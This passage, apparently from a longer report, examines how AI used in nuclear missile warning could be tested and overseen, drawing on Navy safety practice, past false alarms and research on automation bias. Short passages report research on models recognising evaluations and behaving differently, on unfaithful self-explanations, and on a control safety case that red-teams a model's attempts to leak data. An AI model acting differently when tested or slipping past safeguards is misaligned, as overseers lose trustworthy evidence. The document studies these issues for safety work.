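Such an office could copy the Navy's concurrence process, but reviewers would have less to work with. Suppose the vendor wants to retrain the model because it keeps mistaking a new space rocket for a missile. A satellite engineer can check the new data, and a duty officer can judge whether the new alarm display makes sense, but no reviewer's expertise covers the weights themselves. If an engineer suspects that the new version will miss unusually low-flying missiles, he can't support the objection with a calculation, as he could for a valve, and the vendor can't refute it with one. They can only propose tests. The dissent would still be worth recording, since it might lead to a test that nobody had thought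 of.

The Pentagon's closest equivalent to SUBSAFE's safety office is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who tests weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office from 94 people to about 45, as James O'Donnell reported in *The Pentagon Is Gutting the Team That Tests AI and Weapons Systems* (2025). Offices that develop and buy AI also test it, but they have schedules to meet.

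### What would count as evidence?

Before a reactor first starts up, Naval Reactors picks some critical components and traces each one's records as far back as they go. Auditors could do the same for an AI model, with mixed results.

| Question about a reactor component | Equivalent question about the launch model | Could an honest vendor answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who installed it, and who inspected the work? | Who trained this version, and who checked the training? | Yes |
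| Where are the test records? | Which events did the testers use, and had the model already seen them in training? | Yes, if the vendor kept the two sets apart |
| Where did the material come from? | Where did each training example come from? | Usually for a small classifier, rarely for a large language model |
| Did the metal meet its toughness requirement? | Do the weights have a property that ensures the model will detect an attack? | No, because nobody knows what property to require |

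Engineers know how the toughness of steel relates to cracking, so they can use a toughness test on a small piece of metal to help predict how a hull will hold up at depths it hasn't reached. Nobody has a similar theory connecting a model's weights to its behaviour in an attack. Training records could prove that the vendor followed every step of its procedure, but not that the procedure produces a model that works. The main evidence therefore has to come from testing the model's behaviour.

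Testing for false alarms is hard but possible. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 representative events without an error. With one false alarm, the requirement rises to about 47,000 events, and with two, to about 63,000. A model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would have only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 events without a false alarm.

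The events also have to be representative. Thirty thousand recordings of routine space launches and sunlit clouds would provide little evidence of how a system would perform in a crisis in which another country is moving its forces and testing missiles.

There are no real attacks on which to test how often the model misses one. By the same rule, 300 simulated attacks without a miss would support the claim that the model detects 99 percent of attacks like the simulated ones. But suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the simulation leaves out some feature of a real attack that would cause the model to miss it. The chance of detecting a real attack is then at most about 90 percent, even with 300,000 simulations instead of 300.

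Simulations can also mislead the model during training. If every attack in its training data comes from a simulator and every harmless event from a real sensor, the model may learn to recognise the simulator, perhaps from noise that is slightly too clean. It would then score perfectly on more simulated attacks but could rate a real attack harmless because the data came from a real sensor. Engineers can guard against this by simulating harmless events too, and by testing the model on recordings of real missile tests. These recordings are useful evidence of what a missile looks like to the sensors, but they reveal little about a large attack because the tests usually involve only one or a few missiles, on a route that the country firing them often announces in advance.

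### Accidents that begin in procurement

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that testing often comes too late to make military software safe. He says normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both start when a military begins to use a system, years after designers and officials have made many of the important decisions. He blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements first and then design, build and test in order. Operators first try the system near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

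One of his cases is USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Her automated air-defence system, Aegis, which Scharre later praised other crews for managing well, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this. He recalled that the Navy and RCA discussed the written software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

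In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software grew as the computer ran, and the battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already found the error and written a correction, but they hadn't hurried to install it because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Training exercises had also revealed that Patriots had trouble telling friend from foe before they shot down friendly jets in 2003. The Navy had modernised the navigation system on USS *John S. McCain*, the destroyer whose crew lost track of which screen controlled the steering, without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment.

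Ding contrasts these with planning software that Kessel Run, the Air Force's own development unit, built in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul overloaded the software, the developers made several repairs within 12 hours, based on what users told them they needed.

Three accidents and one success can't establish a general rule. Ding chose the accidents because each had been used to illustrate the older theories, which makes them a fair test of whether he can add something. But he doesn't examine waterfall systems that worked safely, or accidents in software built in short cycles. Naval Reactors complicates his argument because it fixes strict requirements early and has a very good record. However, it also involves operators early, assigning a crew to a new ship years before the reactor runs and having current operators help arrange the equipment.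 This supports his point about operators but suggests that firm requirements don't have to exclude them.

In Ding's account of Aegis, government auditors found that threats on the Navy's test range came from a predictable area, and that crews could tell a test was about to start when other aircraft left. Some language models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that the best models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues) warns that this makes tests before release less reliable, since a model may behave differently when it recognises one. A small sensor classifier can't recognise a test, but a system that summarises intelligence reports might.

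Warning officers should therefore help design a launch model's display and decide what it reports, well before anyone writes the final requirements. Ding himself doubts that developers should keep changing software after release when the stakes are as high as in nuclear command and control.

### Frozen versions and vendor updates

Commands could apply re-entry control to a model by freezing the version they have tested. This is easier with software than with a submarine, where no inspector can check every weld in seconds. An inspector can confirm that quickly that the copy of a model in use is the certified one, by checking a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anybody alters even one weight.

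The certification boundary should include the model's weights, the code that prepares the sensor data, the alarm threshold, the software and chips that run the model, and the officer's display. Anthropic's faults of 2025 were all in the equipment and software around its models, so a certificate covering only the weights would have missed them.

A frozen model can still go out of date, because new rockets appear, satellites age, and a replacement satellite may measure heat slightly differently. The Navy periodically inspects hulls and valves, and a frozen model could likewise be retested on recent events at fixed intervals and whenever a sensor changes. Some updates will still be necessary, and each would reopen the certification.

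Commercial companies replace models often and usually retire the old ones within a few years, so a command that wanted a frozen version would need its own copy. Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of January 2026, instead favors quick updates. Its main criteria for buying AI models include whether the department can use the latest ones within 30 days of their public release. That may suit office work, but the hypothetical warning sensors would record only about 80 new events in 30 days. The false-alarm test needs 30,000, so nearly all the evidence for an update would have to come from old recordings.

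As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get planned changes approved in advance. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, final since December 2024, a manufacturer can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A warning command could approve small adjustments to the alarm threshold this way. Retraining would be a poor candidate because its side effects are so hard to predict.

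### Safety cases

Some AI researchers hope to replace a fixed list of requirements with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants. These arguments suit new technology because developers can use whatever evidence is relevant. Their weakness is that the people writing them usually want the system approved.

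An RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after a fuel leak, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had left 40 percent of the identified hazards open. The U.S. Navy's reviewers had found the same complacency in SUBSAFE two decades earlier, but SUBSAFE had an independent office with the power to withhold a certificate.

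*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, shows how a safety argument might work for a model that nobody fully understands. Its example is an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak secrets. A separate team makes a model try as hard as it can to leak data past the company's safeguards, and the company uses the results to estimate the risk. The argument doesn't require proof that the agent has good intentions, but it depends on the attacking team being good enough and on the safeguards working as well in real use as in the test.

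*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Stephen Barrett and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident anyone can be in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues worked through an example about AI and cyberattacks and found it hard to justify a number for their confidence, though trying to do so improved the argument. A commander who reads that a model is "safe with 95 percent confidence" would need to know whether that figure came from counting events or from people's judgement.

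The launch model could probably have a sound safety case for the modest job of filtering out obvious noise. The argument would be that the certified version is the one running, that its false-alarm rate on real events is low, and that officers would still learn from the radars of any launch it wrongly discarded. Only the last claim concerns a real attack, and it depends on the radars and on keeping their data away from the model, both of which engineers can test.

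A safety case for using the model to tell commanders whether an attack is real would depend on the model's accuracy in a real attack, which nobody can test. The case might also include the claim that an officer will notice when the model is wrong and overrule it. That claim needs evidence too, because it assumes that the officer will question the model's score.

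## Questioning and backup on watch

The Navy's reactor programme deliberately trains its people to question what they see and to speak up about it. Recruits learn a short list of watchstanding principles, which are rules for how to behave on duty. Derek Meier, who learned them as a Navy reactor operator and now trains power-station staff, describes seven in Power Magazine's *Principles-Based Operations*. His first instructor began drilling the class in them at once, he recalls in Power Magazine. The rest of the Navy teaches nearly the same list. Naval Safety Command's *Formality and Communication Breakdown*, a bulletin for surface crews, has these six:

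- Integrity: do the job properly and record it truthfully.
- Level of knowledge: know the plant and keep learning about it.
- Procedural compliance: follow the written procedure, with no shortcuts.
- Questioning attitude: look into anything that seems wrong.
- Forceful backup: speak up and act when a colleague is making a mistake.
- Formality: use standard commands, and repeat orders back word for word.

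Meier's seventh is ownership, which means treating the plant as your own responsibility.

According to Drilling Contractor's *Learning from a zero-incident industry*, which recommends the Navy's methods to oil drillers, every crew member should maintain a questioning attitude by continually asking what is most likely to go wrong, what the first signs would look like and what he would do about them. A sailor who has already thought about what he expects to see is more likely to notice when something else happens.

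Formality can fail even when people observe it. The Navy's bulletin describes an amphibious ship that was about to launch 11 armoured vehicles from its stern. A sailor phoned for permission, which the crew called "green well", and was told "Wait one". Because he was expecting permission, he heard "Green well" and repeated that back. The sailor at the other end was too surprised to correct him in time, and all 11 vehicles left while the ship was turning. Nobody was hurt.

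### Following a procedure and objecting to it

The programme requires sailors to follow written procedures and also expects junior sailors to object. These demands are compatible because objecting doesn't permit a sailor to do something else. If a procedure tells him to open a valve after a pump has stopped, and he finds the pump still running, he can't open the valve or invent his own step. He stops, leaves the equipment in a safe state and tells his supervisor, who either finds out why the pump is running or gets the procedure changed. Some emergencies leave no time for this, so crews memorise the first actions to take in them.

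Meier explains that a quiet workaround is worse than an objection because it leaves the faulty procedure or broken part as it was, and the operator eventually teaches the shortcut to somebody who doesn't know the reason for it. *Machine Failing* cites a looser view from research on high-reliability organisations, which credits experienced operators' freedom to get round certain bureaucratic procedures. The Navy's stricter rule lets the operator halt the work but not redesign it.

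Another case in the bulletin shows why obedience isn't enough. A ship was about to test-fire a gun designed to shoot down missiles at close range. The script told the crew to check the gun's direction before switching it to firing mode instead of afterwards, and the operator had also left out a setting. The gun swung from the port side to dead ahead and fired about 140 rounds, which landed a mile in front of the ship. The junior officer of the deck had noticed that the gun was pointing the wrong way, but he didn't immediately call "cease fire".

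### Looking for dissent

When nobody objects at a meeting, it may be because everyone agrees or because nobody wants to object first. Naval Reactors staff told NASA that even when there are no differing opinions, management must make sure that somebody examines the issue critically. Rickover wanted staff who could argue the opposing view as forcefully as their own.

The programme uses a disaster from outside the Navy to teach this. On the evening before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather, because rubber seals called O-rings might fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. When a NASA official asked whether anyone on the conference call disagreed, nobody spoke. The Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

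The Knolls laboratory began giving a three-hour seminar on the *Challenger* accident in 1996. It starts with the engineering and the timeline, then the group discusses why objections to the launch failed. The seminar draws partly on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which argues that engineers and managers had come to accept damaged seals as normal over several flights. By 15 May 2003 Knolls had given the seminar 143 times, to more than 5,000 of the programme's staff. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended that day's session, three and a half months after NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*.

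The attendance figure is evidence of effort, but nobody has published data on whether people who took the seminar object more often. The lesson seems sound, because asking for disagreement at the end of a meeting does little if the people who disagree have already lost the argument.

### USS *Greeneville*

The best-documented failure of backup in the submarine force is the 2001 collision between USS *Greeneville* and the Japanese training ship *Ehime Maru* off Hawaii. The *Greeneville* was carrying 16 civilian visitors, and her captain was finishing the trip with an emergency surfacing to show them what the submarine could do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the crew knew before the collision.

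Sonar had been tracking the *Ehime Maru* for about an hour. To estimate a ship's distance, a submarine holds a steady course, then turns and holds another, and measures how the direction of the ship's sound changes. Navy procedures called for three minutes on each course, but the captain held the first for less than 25 seconds. The NTSB calculated that holding both for the full time would have shown a change of about 50 degrees, instead of about 10, and revealed that the ship was close. The captain had also given an inexperienced officer five minutes to prepare for periscope depth, which he later said even a veteran would have found difficult.

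The captain then announced that he had a "good feel" for the ships in the area. As the submarine rose, the computer that estimates other ships' positions put the *Ehime Maru* within 4,000 yards, but the technician running it discounted the result. Visitors were standing between him and the paper chart on which he should have been plotting contacts, and he didn't ask them to move. The second-in-command said nothing either.

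NTSB's *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville* gives the probable cause as poor communication among the senior members of the watch team, together with the captain's decision to surface. A senior staff officer in the Pacific submarine force thought that the watch team trusted their captain and didn't speak up when they should have. But every crew member interviewed said he had never doubted the captain's assessment. If that is true, the captain's confidence had stopped them from forming an objection at all.

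*Greeneville*'s captain was popular, and sailors wanted to stay on his boat. The captain of *Hampton*, whose crew faked the reactor water tests, shouted at people in public. Crews can stay silent under either kind of captain, so a friendly atmosphere isn't good evidence that people will object. The Navy now requires the officers of every submarine to train on the *Greeneville* case each year.

Silence is common in civilian crews too. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline for *Silence That May Kill* (2012). Respondents reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they thought they should have. By then, airlines had been training crews to speak up for decades.

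### Three false alarms

Questioning has a better record in missile warning, at least in the cases that became public. When the training attack appeared on NORAD's screens on 9 November 1979, duty officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none had detected any missiles. This took about six minutes, during which fighters took off and the President's airborne command post left without him. *Machine Failing* refers to "retaliation measures", but these were precautions and nobody ordered an attack. It also reports that, by coincidence, a circuit at a ground station failed briefly at the same moment, when officers needed the sensors to check the warning.

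Accounts conflict on who heard about these alarms. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoir that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning about a huge Soviet attack and was a minute from telephoning the President when another call cancelled the alarm. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November 1979 alarm, but that one came mid-morning in Washington. The time of the call better fits the alarm of 3 June 1980.

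That night, the faulty chip put missiles on the screens at Strategic Air Command, and bomber crews started their engines. The command's duty staff checked with NORAD, whose sensors showed nothing. The number of missiles displayed kept changing in a way that made no sense for a real attack, and the Pentagon's screens didn't match Strategic Air Command's. Officers stood the bombers down after a few minutes.

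Alarms were frequent, so officers had plenty of practice. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that the warning system had produced 3,703 routine alarms in 18 months. In 147 cases officers had to judge whether they might be seeing an attack, and four led to a higher alert for bombers or missile units.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Radars couldn't confirm it until the missiles came over the horizon, about a quarter of an hour later. Petrov asked the operators who watched the satellites' pictures, and they saw no missiles. He told the BBC in 2013 that under the rules he was supposed to go by the computer instead. He reported a false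 alarm anyway, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He had only a few minutes to decide, and he later said he had been about half sure he was right. Investigators attributed the alert to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov said his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, while he had a civilian education. Most of the details come from interviews he gave years later. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed how much had depended on him, arguing that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war because the Soviet leadership required confirmation from several sources. The Russian government had its own reasons to say so, but Petrov was only the first of several people who would have had to believe the alarm.

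These officers tested each alarm by asking what else they should be seeing if it were true, and looking for that. They didn't need to know why the computer had raised it. An officer can question an opaque model in the same way if he has separate evidence and enough time to get it. But all three alarms were false, so the sceptics were bound to look wise, and the cases don't show how long careful officers would take to accept a real one.

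### Asking a model for its reasons

Duty officers may have to judge a warning before separate evidence arrives, because the radars may not yet be able to pick up the missile. At that point, the officers may have only the satellite data and the model's score.

If a colleague had judged the event, the officer could ask for his reasons. The colleague might misreport them, even sincerely, but he could point to something the officer can check, such as a track that bends the wrong way. A small classifier gives only a number, and a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, as the experiment with hidden hints showed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model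 how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Questioning a model's answer can make it less accurate. In *Are You Sure?*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged the answers of ten language models, whether right or wrong. The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17 percent on average. Newer models may be less prone to this. But if an officer asks "are you sure?" and the model changes its assessment, the change is weak evidence about the missile.

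A model also can't supply much of a questioning attitude. Meier describes this attitude as an operator's sense that something isn't right, even outside his own area. A launch classifier scores only the measurements it receives, so it wouldn't detect that the officers next door are running an exercise.

### How often people go along with a machine

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). A false message warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that hadn't been there.

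In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced about 46 percent.

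The largest experiment on military decisions, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Switching to the algorithm's wrong advice is a sign of automation bias, while refusing its good advice is a sign of algorithm aversion. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser sounded also affected the results.

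Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The researchers thought the result could go either way, because soldiers in a hurry might rely on the machine, while training in high-stakes decisions might make them careful. They emailed 529 cadets, of whom 236 finished the survey, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were better than the comparison group at judging how much to trust the algorithm.

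The result is encouraging, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to training, so the difference may come from the kind of person West Point admits. They answered a survey that took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a tiny amount of course credit, and they faced no real missile threat. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

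Very accurate systems seem to be the hardest to question. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The launch-scoring model is almost always right about harmless events, so officers would be tempted to stop checking it.

Extra effort can also discourage people from questioning AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions. Reviewers accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. A warning centre could expect the same if officers had to write a report whenever they overruled the model, but not when they agreed with it.

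Distrust of a system can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues count USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner in 1988 as a case of algorithm aversion, because they hold that the Aegis system correctly identified the plane and the crew rejected the identification. But the display made it hard to see that the plane was climbing, so the crew may have misread the system rather than overruled it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

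During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Army crews accepted a machine's wrong answer in combat. On 23 March a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's friend-or-foe signal didn't identify it to the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to the headquarters that could have told them what else was in the sky. They fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

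Ten days later, Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so readying them was enough for it to fire. The missiles hit an American Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, though nobody in the chain of command had decided to shoot at an aircraft.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that operators had learned to trust the software of a system designed for heavy missile attacks. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots faced nine missile attacks, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Real launches are also rare, so most of the launch model's alarms are false. The Patriot crews needed to start by assuming that a target was probably friendly, and neither the software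 nor their training led them to do so.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had objected to at least part of the system much earlier. He recalled in *Machine Failing* that he had tested an early version of the operators' controls and found that an insect landing on them could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

The incidents don't prove that automation bias alone was responsible. A crew with no outside link and one minute to act had few ways to question anything. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, whose cases include Army and Navy air defence, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures.

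### Remedies on the watch floor

A warning centre could hide the model's score until the officer has recorded his own judgement. He could then serve as an independent check, like the separate radar in the launch example. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1 percent of the model's alarms are real. If the officer, like the radar, would wrongly confirm only 1 in 100 false alarms, an alarm that he and the model agree on is real about half the time. If he instead sees the score first, and agrees with 80 percent of the false alarms and nearly all the real ones, an alarm they agree on is real only a little over 1 percent of the time. The actual gain from hiding the score would be smaller than in this example, because an event strange enough to fool the model might also fool the officer.

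Experiments give the idea partial support. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer and were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed themselves. The cadets and the public in the target experiments also answered before they saw any advice, so doing so did not remove whatever bias remained.

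The centre would have to hide the score for every event that officers judge. If the screen hid it only for alarms, officers could tell from the blank space that there was an alarm. There are about three events a day, so recording a judgement on each is practical.

Officers also need a way to see the sensor data that doesn't pass through the model. In 1979 and 1980 they could telephone the sites, where staff were looking at their own equipment. A system that merges satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one assessment could remove this check without anyone deciding to, especially if the sites began to use the same software. A command could keep a separate display and require each site to report what its own sensors show before it sees the model's score. Some officers would need regular practice to stay good at reading that display. In the first three minutes it might hold only raw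 satellite data, which is roughly what Petrov's operators had and was still useful to him.

A third remedy is to assign somebody to object. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Israel was surprised again, this time by Hamas. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups thought of more original ideas when a member really disagreed than when one was playing devil's advocate.

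Because most alarms are false, an objector on a warning watch could say "probably false" every time and be right 99 times in 100, but his colleagues would soon stop listening. He would be more useful if he asked, as Petrov did, what a real attack should look like and which parts of it are missing. Before his watch, he could write down how many missiles to expect, from where, on which sensors and by what minute. His questions would use up time in a real attack, so the command would have to settle in advance how many he may ask and when the officer in charge must stop answering them.

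## Carrying out a launch order on a ballistic-missile submarine

A launch order reaches the crew of a ballistic-missile submarine only after other people have judged the missile warning. Unlike an officer judging that warning, the crew can't ask what else they should be seeing if the attack were real. Their job is to make sure that the order is genuine and then carry it out.

### On patrol

A missile submarine's only job is deterrent patrol, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Interviews* (2021). Each boat has two crews, called Blue and Gold, that take turns. The U.S. Navy's *SUBPAC Commands* reports that the boats average 77 days at sea followed by 35 days of maintenance in port. A boat on that cycle is at sea about 69 percent of the time, so nine or ten of the 14 boats would be out at once if none were in a long overhaul. The submarines' missiles carry more than two-thirds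 of the country's deployed nuclear warheads, according to Wolfe (2026), the admiral who runs Strategic Systems Programs.

On patrol, the boat listens for radio messages but almost never transmits, because a signal could reveal its position. It doesn't even acknowledge a launch order. John Weinstein, who worked on nuclear policy for the Navy, described the system in a late-1980s article for the Naval Submarine League, an association that supports the submarine force. Ground stations, ships and aircraft broadcast on several radio bands, and an agency outside the Navy checked how well each boat had kept in contact. Weinstein reported that contact with boats on alert had been virtually unbroken for two decades. He wanted to persuade arms negotiators not to cut the submarine force in favour of land-based missiles, so he had reason to present its communications well, and outsiders couldn't see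 the agency's data.

### From message to missile

The exact launch procedure is secret. The most detailed unclassified account comes from Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain who managed nuclear weapons safety work at the Applied Physics Laboratory, a Navy contractor. He wrote it for the Naval Submarine League in the late 1990s to correct the film *Crimson Tide*, in which a captain and his second-in-command fight over an incomplete order. His account and Weinstein's together give roughly this sequence:

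1. The boat receives an emergency action message. This short code tells the crew which forces are to fire, at which targets and when.
2. Two people decode the message and check its format. The captain and the second-in-command check it separately.
3. The crew opens a sealed code from a safe that no one person can open alone. It must match the code in the message exactly.
4. Meanwhile, the crew uses the message to work out the combination of another safe, which holds a key the captain needs.
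5. The captain announces over the loudspeakers that nuclear weapons have been released. The second-in-command makes a similar announcement on a separate telephone circuit, and the missile crew must hear both.
6. The captain and the weapons officer check the missiles' targets. The weapons officer fires with a trigger that he keeps locked up himself.

The captain can stop the process at any point, and a cancelling order could still reach a boat that hadn't fired. For *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*, Sagalyn (2015) watched a shortened drill aboard USS *Pennsylvania* in which the crew simulated launching three missiles. The weapons officer's trigger looked like a black joystick, while the one for a real launch is red.

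Drills also use different words from a real launch. Lyman explains that no exercise includes an announcement that nuclear weapons have been released, so a sailor who hears that announcement knows it is real. NORAD did not separate training from real warnings this way in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on its real displays.

The safe that holds the captain's key dates from 1997. Other American nuclear weapons already had locks that needed a code from outside, but the Navy had argued for years that a submarine launch involved too many people for a lock to be necessary. In 1992 a commission under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons and recommended a lock for submarines too. A team on shore now sets the combination, and each half of the team knows only half of it.

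According to Lyman, the commission dismissed the idea of a rogue crew, and the Navy mainly gained a second way to confirm that an order was real. Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, gave a more worrying reason for tighter checks. He wrote that Pentagon investigators in the 1990s had found an electronic back door through which hackers might have reached a transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines. If he was right, the crews' ability to spot a false order mattered more than the Navy admitted at the time.

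### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the basic difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Most safeguards that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet.

The designers let either of two parts work alone where they feared that a launch would fail, and required both where they feared that an unauthorised launch would succeed. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one opens the safe. If each lock jams once in 1,000 tries, and the faults are independent, both will jam only once in a million tries. To steal the combination from the shore team, however, a thief would have to corrupt both halves of the team. If each half has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted, the chance of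 corrupting both is also 1 in a million.

When the Navy ordered the safe, it put the ability to launch ahead of the other requirement. The new system was not allowed to delay a launch, lengthen the message or make the missiles less reliable.

The evidence on whether the missiles would always work when ordered to launch comes from test flights. Strategic Systems Programs had counted 197 successful Trident II launches by September 2025. That count leaves out failures, so it doesn't give a success rate, and Britain's two most recent tests of the same missile, in 2016 and 2024, both failed. Tests also don't show how people would behave in a real launch, because the crew knows the missile isn't aimed at a city.

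The record on "never" is longer. *Navy marks 4000th ballistic missile submarine patrol* (WTKR, 2014) reports that the Navy celebrated its 4,000th missile-submarine patrol in September 2014. There is no known unauthorised launch, and the Navy couldn't have hidden one. By the rule of three, 4,000 patrols without a launch rule out a rate higher than about 1 in 1,300 patrols, which is weak reassurance for an event this terrible. The number of people who would have to cooperate in an unauthorised launch is better evidence.

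No ballistic-missile submarine crew has ever received a real launch order, so their patrols don't show whether crews would carry one out. The patrols also can't show whether a crew would reject a convincing forgery, unless somebody has secretly tried one.

### Missiles on the crane

A missile is most likely to have an accident when people move it. In November 1981, according to press reports, a winch at the American base in Holy Loch, Scotland, let an armed Poseidon missile fall several metres before a brake caught it. In November 2003, sailors at Bangor, Washington, reportedly hoisted a Trident missile out of its tube while a ladder was still inside, and the ladder pierced the nose cone. The Navy dismissed the commander of the weapons facility but didn't publicly confirm what had happened. Neither case caused an explosion.

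The Soviet Navy had a worse accident in October 1986, when seawater leaked into a missile tube on the submarine K-219 and reacted with the liquid fuel. The explosion and its aftermath killed four men, and the boat sank. American missiles avoid that danger by burning solid propellant, but some solid propellants can detonate.

Congress asked three physicists to review the safety of American nuclear weapons. Their report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), singled out the Trident II missile. To fit a long-range missile inside a submarine, its designers had mounted the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor instead of on top of it. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it and the motor detonated, fragments could hit every warhead from the side. That might set off the conventional explosive inside a warhead and scatter plutonium, or cause a nuclear explosion.

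Safer materials existed for both the warhead's explosive and the missile's third-stage propellant. The explosive in the W88, the Navy's newest warhead, could detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while an insensitive explosive could survive an impact at more than 1,000. About a thousandth of an ounce of explosive could set off the propellant, while a safer type needed more than 350 ounces.

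| Safer choice | Cost to the missile |
|---|---|
| Propellant that won't detonate | Less than 4 percent of maximum range |
| Insensitive explosive in the warheads | About 10 percent of range, or one warhead of the eight, or slightly less powerful warheads |

Officials had turned down the insensitive explosive in 1983 because they wanted the missiles to carry a full load to full range and thought submarines and their bases were isolated enough to make the difference in safety insignificant. Drell and colleagues argued that nobody had calculated the odds properly, and that new three-dimensional computer models had shown some older estimates to be too low. They didn't claim that the officials had been wrong about the odds.

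Earlier press reports were more alarming but less reliable. The Los Angeles Times (1990) repeated a Washington Post story that a propellant fire could make the W88 warhead spread debris or detonate. Neither newspaper had the classified analysis. The panel worried about a loading accident that detonated the missile's motor.

The government kept the design. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded in 1995 that the retirement of older weapons and changes in handling had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, and that Drell no longer thought a redesign worthwhile. The group campaigns against new warheads, so it had reason to welcome that conclusion, but Drell could easily have corrected the paper if it had misreported his view.

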